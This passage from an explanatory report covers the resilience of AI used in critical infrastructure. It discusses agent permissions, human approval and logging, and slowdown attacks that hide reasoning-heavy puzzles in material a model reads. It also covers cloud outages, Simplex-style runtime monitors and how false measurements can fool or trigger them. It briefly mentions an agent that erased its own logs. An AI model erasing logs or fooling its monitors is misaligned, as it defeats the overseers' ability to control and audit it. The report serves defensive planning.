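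The attacker can still make the first model enter a false interval, but cannot instruct the second model to do something else. If the permitted range is three to six months, the worst result is an inspection three months late. The system is also less flexible, because an urgent safety warning that does not fit the form has to go to a person, and the utility has to notice the warning.

#### Human approval

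The guidance on agents calls for human approval of high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Approval is most useful for actions nobody can undo. Staff can cancel a mistaken order for a spare part, but they may not be able to recover deleted logs, and they cannot take back contaminated water that has reached people's homes.

If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes ten hours. Requiring approval for only ten of them cuts that to half an hour. Requiring approval for every action may also be less safe than requiring it for a few, because a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is likely to stop reading them closely.

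The person also needs information that did not pass through the manipulated model. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "Supplier recommends a longer interval", the engineer will probably approve the change. If it also shows the pump's service history and the interval in the original manual, the engineer may spot the problem.

#### Logs that identify the agent

CISA's advice to log an AI system under its own identity applies to agents too, but investigators also need to know who gave the agent its task and what it had read before acting. The utility should therefore record the requester's name with every action. David C suggests recording the model's full input, output and tool use. With those records, an investigator could find the white line in the bulletin.

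The agent must not be able to edit the logs, or it could erase them as the patching agent did. Full records take up storage and may contain confidential information, which makes them another target for thieves. Someone also has to examine them. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agent had done to the Medicare site, but only after a review almost two months later.

### What governments advise

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. In a summary of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends introducing agents gradually. The agencies also advise planning for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over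 efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish, a technology company. Resilience engineers similarly hold that a system should keep working when one of its parts cannot be trusted.

The advice is stricter than current practice. The same guidance notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again warned about the combination of autonomy, access to tools and operational privileges, but encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber security. Companies may also be adopting agents faster than they develop controls for them. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

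It is also hard to judge which tasks are "low-risk". Rescheduling an inspection is usually clerical work, but it can do harm if an attacker controls the agent. To judge the risk, David C suggests imagining that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. If a maintenance agent has unrestricted access to the calendar, every backup pump in the town could miss its inspection. With the two-week limit, the worst outcome is a series of slightly late inspections, which the utility can probably accept.

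## What happens when the AI or its supplier stops working?

Limiting an AI agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do, but it doesn't help staff who rely on the agent when it stops responding. This can happen because an attacker overloads the computers that run the model, a fire breaks out at the supplier's data centre, or the supplier withdraws the model.

### Overloading a model

The oldest method is flooding, in which an attacker sends a service more requests than it can process. If a server can answer 100 requests a minute and an attacker adds 900 to the usual 50, a genuine request has about a one in ten chance of being answered in the first minute. Providers respond by limiting how many requests each customer can send, with a typical limit of ten a minute according to *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

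An attacker can get around such limits by sending requests that take more work to process. Researchers call inputs that waste a model's time or energy "sponge examples". In early experiments, a 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

Reasoning models have made this easier. They generate intermediate steps before the answer, and the number of steps varies with the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

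cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost of processing one token. At 50 tokens a second, 500 reasoning tokens take 10 seconds, and 20,000 take almost 7 minutes. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-looking questions that cause very long reasoning. The questions produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, and six to seven times as many tokens in total as ordinary questions. Detectors that checked both the questions and the responses missed more than 98% of them.

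The attacker may not need an account. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in material that a model reads while answering someone else's question. This is a form of prompt injection, but the user still gets a correct answer, so the only visible signs are the delay and a higher bill. On three sets of questions, the number of reasoning tokens rose 12-fold, 13-fold and 46-fold. The puzzles did not have to be hard for people. Three older models used about 21,000 reasoning tokens on an average Sudoku, but only about 9,000 on an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. Kumar and colleagues found that newer models are more exposed, using up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens at a higher price per token.

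#### Does one slow request delay everyone else?

An attacker can slow an AI service with relatively few requests if each one needs a lot of computing time. If 90 of 100 requests need one minute each and the attacker's other ten need ten minutes each, the attacker uses 100 of the 190 minutes. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, malicious requests made up 10% of traffic but used 64.3% of computing time, and roughly halved the number of normal requests the service could handle.

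In tests on their own servers, Li and colleagues sent ten malicious prompts a minute to a small model running on four gaming graphics cards. After the 80th prompt, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed. On a larger server with 16 processors, five prompts a minute made responses up to 100 times slower.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long answers do much less harm to other users when the server runs modern software. Older software processes requests in batches and waits for the longest one to finish before starting the next batch. Modern software uses continuous batching, which starts a waiting request as soon as any other finishes. Even when attackers sent half to three-quarters of the requests, normal users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first word of an answer. Li and colleagues used simpler software in their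 four-card test, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

Continuous batching is not a complete defence. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that fills the server's memory so that new requests cannot start, making normal users wait up to 742 times as long. The memory of a utility's only AI server is probably much easier to fill than that of a large provider, which can spread requests over many machines.

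### When a correct answer arrives too late

These attacks mainly affect language models. A simple demand forecaster does the same arithmetic for every input, so a strange input can make its answer wrong but not slow. However, Li and colleagues cite attacks that slow down camera and laser sensing in vehicles.

Suppose the utility adds a reasoning model to its grid assistant to read field crews' notes before each recommendation. A line rated at 100 MW is carrying 110 MW, and protective equipment will disconnect it after ten minutes. The dispatcher needs three minutes to check a recommendation and carry it out. The model normally takes 30 seconds, and the table applies slowdowns of the size researchers have measured to that time.

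| Slowdown | Recommendation arrives after | Dispatcher finishes after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | The line stays in service |
| 7 times | 3.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | The line stays in service |
| 13 times | 6.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes | The line stays in service, with 30 seconds to spare |
| 46 times | 23 minutes | 26 minutes | The line disconnected 16 minutes earlier |

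The recommendation is the same in every row, so an accuracy test would give the model full marks in all four cases. In the last case, though, the neighbouring line has already had to take the extra power. Following the recommendation at that point may also be dangerous, because the model calculated it for the grid as it was before the power shifted.

The utility can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the assistant's answer. If the dispatcher needs six minutes to find and carry out an action without the assistant, the dispatcher has to stop waiting after four. Capping the length of the model's output also helps, but a cap short enough to stop the attack can make the model useless. On the four-card server, the service was still much slower with a limit of 256 tokens, and only a limit of 128 kept it stable.

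An attacker can also cause delays from the roadside. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, tested models that interpret camera images and choose a robot's next action. They searched for text that makes a model reason at length when it appears on a sign. Across 3,000 road images and three models, the most effective text made a decision take up to 6.96 times as long. Physically printed text caused a slowdown of up to 4.74 times.

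A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in one second and 66 metres in 4.74 seconds. Most readable text does not cause such a delay, and Han and colleagues had to run many trials to find wording that did. But the attacker needs no access to the vehicle or its network, so a designer should not make emergency braking wait for a model of this kind.

### Cloud outages and damaged data centres

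Many AI services run on computers rented from a cloud provider. One of the largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a fault in its northern Virginia region in October 2025 that lasted about 14.5 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says it began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. A database service returned errors first, followed by some of the systems that distribute traffic among servers.

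During an AWS outage, users could not reach ChatGPT or Perplexity, AI services from two different companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). An operator that kept one as a backup for the other would have lost both. To judge whether a backup is independent, an operator has to know which cloud, and preferably which region, each supplier uses.

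In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reports. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. AWS first expected restoration to take at least a day, then warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Fintech News. Businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on the affected services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* names Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank among the affected customers.

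Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, and Amazon repeated its advice to move work elsewhere. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the UAE strike was the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

Cloud customers often guard against a fire or power cut by spreading their work over several data centres in one region. This gives less protection in a war, when an attacker may hit several sites in the same week. Moving the work to another country takes time, and a bank or government agency may need legal permission to take its data abroad.

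### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can also withdraw a model or replace it with a new version while every data centre is running normally. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) is more worried about replacement, because an operator may not notice it. The model keeps answering on time and in the right format, but the answers get worse. Shelby calls this silent degradation and notes that model drift also causes it.

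Suppose a control room uses a rented language model to pick out critical alarms, of which there are 50 a month. The model finds 98% of them, so it misses about one a month. After an update it finds 90% and misses five, but the supplier's status page still shows 100% availability.

The control room can detect the change by giving the model the same 100 old alarms every morning and counting how many it gets right. A fall from 98 to 90 is large enough to investigate, but a fall to 97 could be chance, since the model's answers vary. The check covers only the kinds of alarm in the test set. Shelby acknowledges that such monitoring is considerably harder when an operator reaches the model through a supplier's interface than when it hosts the model itself.

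### Many operators, one supplier

Suppose ten water utilities each use AI to schedule their pumps, and every supplier has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the utilities use ten unrelated suppliers, a failure usually affects only one utility, and the chance that all ten fail on the same day is negligible. If they share one supplier, each utility's daily risk is still 1%, but any failure affects all ten at once. The utilities then cannot lend each other staff, as they could if only one were affected.

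A shared model can also give wrong outputs to all its users at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* warns that a handful of companies build the models other sectors depend on, so one vulnerability in a model can spread to everything built on it. Shelby points out that no company can see this risk from its own records, because it does not know what its competitors or neighbours use. A regulator can see the risk if it collects this information from all of them.

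### AI and infrastructure depend on each other

AI needs electricity, telecoms networks and water for cooling, and the companies that supply them are increasingly using AI. US policy is strengthening this mutual dependence. The national AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared data centre construction a national security imperative and directed infrastructure operators to build AI into their daily work, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

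An AI tool used to restore power can itself depend on that power. Suppose a storm blacks out 120 districts, and engineers can reconnect four an hour with an AI tool or three an hour by hand. The tool's data centre is also blacked out and has generator fuel for 24 hours. When the fuel runs out, the engineers have reconnected 96 districts. Reconnecting the other 24 by hand takes 8 hours, so the whole job takes 32 hours, only two hours longer than if the tool had kept running. But if nobody remembers how to do it by hand, those 24 districts stay without power until someone delivers fuel.

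The utility could break the loop by reconnecting the data centre first, though homes or a hospital might then wait longer for power. It could also keep a copy of the tool in the control room, with its own generator. Chao and colleagues simulated attacks on the demand forecasts used to restart a grid. Those forecasts should have this kind of protection, since operators need them when the power is out.

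In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues argue that infrastructure operators are repeating a mistake from the 1990s, when utilities connected their systems to the internet and only afterwards struggled with the threats this brought. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. They urge governments and companies to act now, applying established practices for introducing risky technology while AI investment is strong enough to cover the cost and before the systems become too expensive to change.

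The comparison with the 1990s is fair, because attackers in Poland and the United States got in through equipment that operators had left exposed to the internet, decades after the problem first appeared. The case for acting immediately is less certain, because nobody knows how long changes will stay affordable, and detailed rules written for today's models may work poorly for the next ones. However, some of the most useful precautions, such as keeping staff who can run a plant by hand, do not depend on which model a utility uses, and they cost much less if the utility takes them before those staff leave.

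Kolasky, one of the three authors, gives more detail on physical infrastructure in a separate HSToday article, *From Code to Concrete*. He wants governments and companies to map the data centres, cables and factories that AI depends on, make sure local emergency services know where the key sites are, and test whether a failure in one part spreads to others. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency and a way to share information about threats. The designation could help officials identify suppliers that many operators share, but each operator would still have to build its own fallback.

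### The AI Resilience Framework

Shelby proposes a five-step method, the AI Resilience Framework, for finding and managing dependence on AI. It builds on rules that require British financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. One of Shelby's examples is a bank whose payments service uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious transactions. The numbers below are invented.

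The bank tries to list every AI component its payments service relies on. Such lists are often incomplete because vendors build AI into products that banks bought for other reasons.

The bank classifies each component by how important it is and what would happen without it. Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if another model could replace it, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual process or simple rules, and "irreducible" if there is no alternative.

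| Tier | Importance to the service | Without the AI component | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No alternative | Tell the board, plan for the supplier's failure, and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler method can take over | Rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | No alternative | Watch for the component becoming more important |
| 4 | Low | Another model can take over | Apply ordinary monitoring |

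The model replaced an older set of fixed rules. It is in Tier 2 if the bank has kept those rules working, and in Tier 1 if the bank has deleted them.

Organizations should set a limit for wrong answers as well as outages. A bank that uses AI to monitor payments might decide that they can run without monitoring for at most two hours. It might also send the model 100 known suspicious transactions each day and treat it as failed if it flags fewer than 90. Without the second limit, a model that flagged only 60 would not count as failed as long as it kept running.

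A test of the fallback should check whether there are enough staff to run it. Shelby writes that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Suppose a bank's model flags 1,000 payments a day and an analyst needs six minutes to check each one. The checks take 100 hours, which is a day's work for about 13 analysts. The old rules are cruder and flag 5,000 payments, which would take about 63 analysts. If the bank employs 13, its fallback will fail on the first day.

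**The bank should add up its dependence on each supplier.** The same company may also provide the bank's customer-service assistant and the tool that reads new customers' documents. Each use may look minor in its own row of the list, but all of them would stop if the supplier did. The bank can make a supplier easier to replace by having its software reach every model through a common interface. It still has to test the replacement model beforehand, because a different model will flag different payments.

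The fourth step is the most valuable because it can show that a component the bank placed in Tier 2 belongs in Tier 1. Shelby illustrated the proposed framework with stylised examples and did not test it in a working company. Its categories also depend on judgement, so two managers could put the same model in different tiers. A water utility could use the same steps but would need to add a limit for physical safety.

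### Are large providers safer than an operator's own servers?

Running the AI in-house avoids dependence on a supplier, but large providers are probably more reliable in most years. If the 14.5-hour AWS outage had been a customer's only interruption in a year, the service would have been available 99.83% of the time. A small utility whose own server was available 99.5% of the time, a hypothetical figure, would lose 44 hours a year. A proper comparison would need outage records from many operators' own servers.

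Large providers also have specialist security staff and can move work between regions, as AWS did after it lost power in the Gulf. The research on overloading also supports using them, since the service that collapsed under ten requests a minute ran on four gaming graphics cards, which is closer to what a small utility might own than to a commercial data centre.

Total downtime can be misleading, however. Suppose staff can run a water plant by hand for 12 hours before they are exhausted. If the utility's own server fails 11 times a year for four hours each time, the water never stops. A single 14.5-hour outage at a cloud provider stops it, even though that is only a third as much downtime. But the utility's own server is the worse option if ransomware disables it for three weeks and nobody on staff knows how to rebuild it.

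An operator can rent a large provider's model for work that can wait, such as maintenance planning, and keep on site whatever the essential function needs. The on-site part can be much simpler than the rented model. For example, a float switch and a person who knows which valve to open may be enough to keep a tank from running dry.

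## How can an essential service keep running while its AI is under attack?

A float switch can keep a water tank from running dry after the AI that runs the pump fails, but the system needs a way to determine when the switch should take over. Control engineers worked on this problem long before modern AI. Their best-known solution is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Engineers now call this wider family of designs runtime assurance.

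### How a monitor hands over to a simpler controller

A Simplex system consists of a main controller, which may be an AI, a safe controller and a monitor. They work in a loop:

1. Sensors report the system's condition to all three parts.
2. The AI proposes an action.
3. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still recover the situation after that action.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If it couldn't, the monitor blocks the action or gives control to the safe controller.
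5. The AI gets control back once the system is comfortably within its limits.

The check in step 3 has to cover what is about to go wrong as well as what is wrong now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time, so the monitor has to act earlier, while braking still works.

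Hobbs and colleagues also describe a real case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive. A runtime assurance system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same design works with an AI in place of the pilot, because the monitor does not depend on how the main controller makes its decisions. A utility can therefore retrain its model without verifying the monitor again. It should still test each new model, because a model that the monitor keeps overriding is of little use.

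Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority. A system can use an AI that is too complex to verify, as long as the AI can act only while the monitor's conditions hold.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a small wheeled robot that drives down a corridor. The monitor and safe controller ran on an isolated part of the robot's computer, with no internet access. They lowered the speed limit as the robot approached a wall or obstacle, and stopped the robot if it came too close. The researchers then simulated an attack that raised the AI's top speed from 1 to 2 metres a second. The monitor slowed the robot near the walls, and the robot still reached the end of the corridor. This was a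 mild test, because the attack changed only the speed commands, and the laser sensor that the monitor relied on still measured distances correctly.

### A monitor for the grid assistant

The grid assistant only gives advice, so the dispatcher does the monitor's job. Suppose the utility now lets the assistant carry out switching actions itself. The safe controller is a fixed rule that lowers one power station's output and raises another's until the flow on the busier line falls.

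Each line is rated at 100 MW, and the monitor has to hand over to the fixed rule before the flow reaches that limit. Suppose the flow can rise by up to 2 MW a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the fixed rule needs two minutes to take effect. The flow could then rise for three minutes after the last satisfactory check, or by 2 × 3 = 6 MW, so the monitor has to hand over at 94 MW.

The lines now carry 88 and 82 MW, and the assistant proposes an action to reduce costs. The monitor simulates the action before allowing it.

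| Predicted flows | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 80 MW | Allow | Both lines stay below 94 MW |
| 97 and 73 MW | Block | Neither line is overloaded, but the fixed rule might act too late if demand rose |
| 115 and 55 MW | Block | The first line would be overloaded |

Blocking an action leaves the connections unchanged, but if growing demand still pushes a line to 94 MW, the fixed rule takes over. If the assistant got control back at 93 MW, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes, so the utility might wait until the flow falls below 85 MW. Nesti and colleagues used a similar gap in another experiment, with a motor that balances a pendulum upright. The safe controller took over when an instability index reached 1, the limit of what it could recover from, and returned control only when the index fell below 0.1.

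Their pendulum monitor also checked that the AI was still sending fresh answers. The grid monitor could do the same, and hand over when an attacker has overloaded the computers running the assistant.

If the line could otherwise carry 100 MW all day, and power from elsewhere costs £50 more per megawatt-hour, the 6 MW margin costs the utility 6 × 24 × £50 = £7,200 a day. A fixed rule that took effect in one minute would cut the margin to 4 MW and the daily cost to £4,800. Researchers are looking for ways to restrict the main controller less. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes switching between several safe controllers, depending on the situation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes checking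 the backup controller while the system is running, so engineers can use one that is too complex to verify in advance.

Finding a safe controller at all is a harder problem for infrastructure. A robot can stop and a drone can often hover or land, but a power grid that stops has failed at its essential function. The fixed rule therefore has to keep the city supplied, perhaps for days. Such a rule is much harder to design and verify than an emergency brake, and it works only while the second power station has output to spare.

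### Attacks on the monitor

A monitor that reads false measurements can approve a dangerous action. Suppose two meters measure the flow on a line, and an attacker can falsify either one.

| What is really happening | Meter A | Meter B |
|---|---|---|
| The flow is 90 MW and the attacker falsifies meter B | 90 | 104 |
| The flow is 104 MW and the attacker falsifies meter A | 90 | 104 |

The readings are identical in both situations, so no monitor can tell them apart, however much computing power it has. A monitor that hands over does so needlessly in the first situation, and one that doesn't misses an overload in the second. A third meter solves the problem because the two uncompromised meters then agree.

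Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves a general version of this for AI that controls mobile phone networks. If an attacker can falsify any *q* measurements and the rest contain no random error, the monitor can guarantee safety only if it could still tell safe conditions from unsafe ones after losing any 2*q* measurements. A single line therefore needs at least 2*q* + 1 meters, which is three to withstand one false reading and five to withstand two.

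A monitor can withstand more false measurements if it also has some that an attacker cannot influence. In the network Al-Eryani analysed, three such measurements raised the number of false ones the monitor could withstand from two to six. The well-protected meter in the earlier example exposed false readings because the attacker could not influence it.

A cautious monitor can act on the most dangerous flow that fits the readings. With readings of 90 and 104 MW, it would treat the flow as 104 MW and hand over control. This is safe, but it lets the attacker trigger a handover at will. Al-Eryani concludes that an attacker who can bring the system to the monitor's threshold "owns the switch", even if the monitor works perfectly.

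The attacker may not need to falsify any measurements. In a mobile network, someone can create poor conditions around a phone, which the phone then reports accurately. On a power grid, someone who had taken over thousands of car chargers could turn them on together and raise the actual load on a power line to 94 MW. Encrypting and signing the measurements would not help, because every reading would be correct.

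If the fixed rule costs £1,000 an hour more than the assistant, an attacker who forces its use for ten hours a day costs the utility £10,000 a day. It would be worse if staff got tired of the interruptions and turned the monitor off. The utility can investigate repeated handovers as a possible attack, and improve the fixed rule until forcing its use achieves little.

An intruder might also tamper with the monitor's own software. Early Simplex designs ran all three parts as programs on the same machine. Later versions moved the monitor and safe controller to a separate chip, and the design in *S3A* also checks the condition of the computer running the main controller. To separate the safe side from the rest of the system, Nesti and colleagues had to reserve two of the robot's processor cores for it and divide the sensors and network ports between the two sides. They also found that the work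 required specialist knowledge.

### Why three models may be little better than one

An operator might instead run several AI models and follow the majority, like the voting computers described earlier. Suppose three models each predict whether a switching action would overload a line. Each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. By the same calculation as before, the chance of a wrong majority is

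3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%.

Now suppose the models share a weakness, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same records, and it makes all three fail in 4% of cases. In the other 96%, each still has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The majority is then wrong in

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7%

of cases, more than six times as many as before. Almost all of these errors come from the shared weakness, so even a hundred more models with the same weakness could not bring the figure below 4%.

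The 4% figure also applies only under ordinary conditions. An attacker who knows which inputs trigger the weakness can send just those inputs and make all three models fail every time.

Products from different suppliers can still share weaknesses, since they may rely on the same underlying model or the same sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to related faults in machine-learning components, which is a reason to combine different methods or kinds of sensor. For the grid assistant, the best check is probably a conventional simulation of the kind described earlier, using data from a separate set of meters. An operator that does use several models can test them on the same cases and count how often they are wrong together, which their individual accuracy scores do not show.

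### Deciding when to stop using the AI

A monitor can check single actions within seconds, but operators also need to decide when to stop using an AI system altogether. In its December 2025 guidance, CISA tells them to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough. CISA lets each operator choose the numbers.

The threshold for withdrawing the AI is a compromise between reacting late and reacting to chance. Suppose the grid assistant makes 12 recommendations an hour and the monitor normally blocks 1% of them. If the utility withdrew the assistant after any blocked action, it would do so in 11% of hours, or two to three times a day. If it waited for three blocked actions within an hour, chance alone would trigger a withdrawal about once in seven months. Waiting is reasonable because the monitor still blocks each dangerous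 action in the meantime. Without a monitor, the utility would need a stricter threshold.

CISA also wants operators to include instructions for bypassing or replacing each AI system in their existing safety and incident procedures. A bypass has to be technically possible, so the guidance suggests asking suppliers whether a product can run without a constant internet connection, and agreeing with them on when the operator can turn off its AI features. Operators have much more bargaining power on these points before they buy the product.

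Where AI changes a controller's logic, CISA recommends requiring a person to step in at set points, such as when a safety threshold is reached, the equipment changes state or an alternative sensor gives a particular reading. Staff can also check the AI against something it does not control. For example, if the AI reports that a pump is healthy, an engineer can measure the pump's vibration or feel whether the casing is hot.

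CISA recommends one-way data flows from the plant to the AI model, which limit the damage attackers can do if they take over the AI server. Some operators enforce them with a data diode, a device that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. This suits an advisory system, because a person can enter its recommendations by hand. An AI that controls equipment directly needs a path back to that equipment, so a utility that gives its AI control loses this protection.

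### Running without suppliers or the internet

On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme to help operators of critical infrastructure keep their services running during a crisis (WaterISAC, *CISA Launches CI Fortify*, 2026). Matthew Rogers, the agency's lead for industrial control systems, said the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails (DataBreachToday, *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios*, 2026).

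TechInformed reports that operators should assume that telecommunications, the internet, vendors and other suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers already have some access to their operational technology. CISA asks them to prepare for isolation, which means disconnecting from outside networks for weeks to months while still supplying critical customers. They should also prepare for recovery, which means repairing or replacing damaged systems during that time, or running them by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), published seven months earlier, sets a target of three months in isolation.

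The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a July guide written with international partners, describes how a fictitious electricity transmission company could isolate itself in stages. The right-hand column below adds what each stage would probably mean for the company's AI.

| Stage | What the company disconnects | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to operational technology | Specialists working elsewhere can no longer log in to fix a model |
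| 2 | Remote access from its own premises | Engineers have to go to the control room |
| 3 | All links between operational technology and other networks | Models in the cloud or on office servers stop receiving data |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' operational technology | Forecasts lose data from neighbouring grids |
| 5 | Everything else outside the vital systems | Only AI that runs entirely inside those systems can continue |

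Even a model that keeps working through the last stage may become less accurate. A demand-forecasting model without its weather feed has to rely on local thermometers, and engineers may be unable to retrain it for three months. The company should therefore know beforehand how accurate the model is without outside data.

Some obstacles to running in isolation are contractual. Software may not start if it cannot contact the supplier's licence server, and TechInformed reports that CISA has asked suppliers to look for such problems. Other obstacles are hidden in the network, such as a plant's reliance on the office for its clock time. The July guide recommends testing all the vital systems in isolation together, because testing only some may miss a dependency.

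Isolation has its own risks. Systems miss security updates, and outside specialists can see less of what is happening. Staff have to bring data in on USB drives, which may carry malicious software.

Isolation also does nothing about an attacker's code that is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, makes this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. His company sells security products, but he is right that intruders often get in through trusted connections long before a crisis. In its 2025 guidance, the Australian agency accounts for this by also asking operators to prove they can completely rebuild their vital systems from offline backups. A backdoor in a locally hosted AI model would survive isolation too, so the operator should be able to run the service without that model until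 engineers have checked or replaced it.

### Can people still run the service by hand?

Most of these plans end with people operating the equipment themselves. The attacks on Minnesota's water systems in July 2026 give some evidence that this works. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the system running until staff restored its communications, and water levels and quality did not suffer. In Braham, which has about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant. For a time the town had only the water in its tower, and it asked residents to use less for a few hours.

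WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept running by switching to manual control, though the results were not always good. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI mentions flooding at some facilities, in addition to the low pressure and boil-water notices described earlier.

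Those crews were taking over from ordinary automation, on equipment that people could still operate by hand. A crew whose AI has chosen every pump setting for ten years may do worse. CISA's warning about lost manual skills applies here, but the best-known measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

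The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen also differs from following a written procedure to start a pump. However, these doctors still did some examinations without AI. A dispatcher who works without the assistant only in a yearly exercise gets much less practice and might lose more skill.

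Dispatchers may also have to take over during the attack or storm that made the AI fail, so they face unusual conditions with little recent practice. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that stress and too much information make human decisions worse in a crisis. Practice on quiet days is therefore not enough. The utility could have each dispatcher work one normal shift a month without the assistant, and use a simulator to rehearse a failure during a storm.

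Staffing may cost more than training. Suppose one dispatcher can manage the grid with the AI assistant, but two are needed without it. A week has 168 hours, so at 35 hours each, it takes about five people to fill the extra post day and night. A utility that plans for three months of isolation has to employ those five people, train staff from other departments, or borrow dispatchers from a neighbour that may also be under attack. If it has already cut the posts because of the AI, it may be able to run the grid manually only until the first shift has to sleep.

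### How much should the AI do alone?

Sharma and Pursiainen argue for bounded autonomy, in which the AI acts alone only within limits that people set according to the task.

| What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Nothing during routine operation | Balancing supply and demand within milliseconds |
| Supervise, and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Approve each action beforehand | Restoring service after an outage |
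| Set the goals and limits | Managing a crisis |

They reason that AI learns from past data and may behave unpredictably in a situation unlike any in that data. An attack often creates such a situation because the attacker chooses the conditions. Their paper is an argument and does not compare the four arrangements in practice.

There are good reasons to give AI more control. People react too slowly to stop some electrical failures from spreading, they make mistakes, and their manual skills may fade despite the utility's efforts to preserve them. If a dispatcher handles 2% of emergencies badly and the AI 1%, requiring the dispatcher's approval could make the service less safe, especially if the approval takes five minutes. As models improve, this will probably be true of more tasks.

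A low average error rate is weak evidence of how an AI system will perform under attack. An assistant that has taken 10,000 safe actions on ordinary days may still fail every time an attacker supplies the right input. One attacker could also mislead the same model at many utilities at once. Human dispatchers can be deceived too, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

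In the Simplex design, a monitor can limit an AI's actions without making every action wait for a person. The utility could let the assistant switch lines by itself when the monitor can check the result and staff can reverse it, but still require a dispatcher's approval before the assistant cuts power to a district. Where even a few seconds' delay would cause a blackout, equipment has to act automatically. Simple protective devices already do this without AI by disconnecting overloaded lines.

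## How is a corrupted model discovered and replaced by one that can be trusted?

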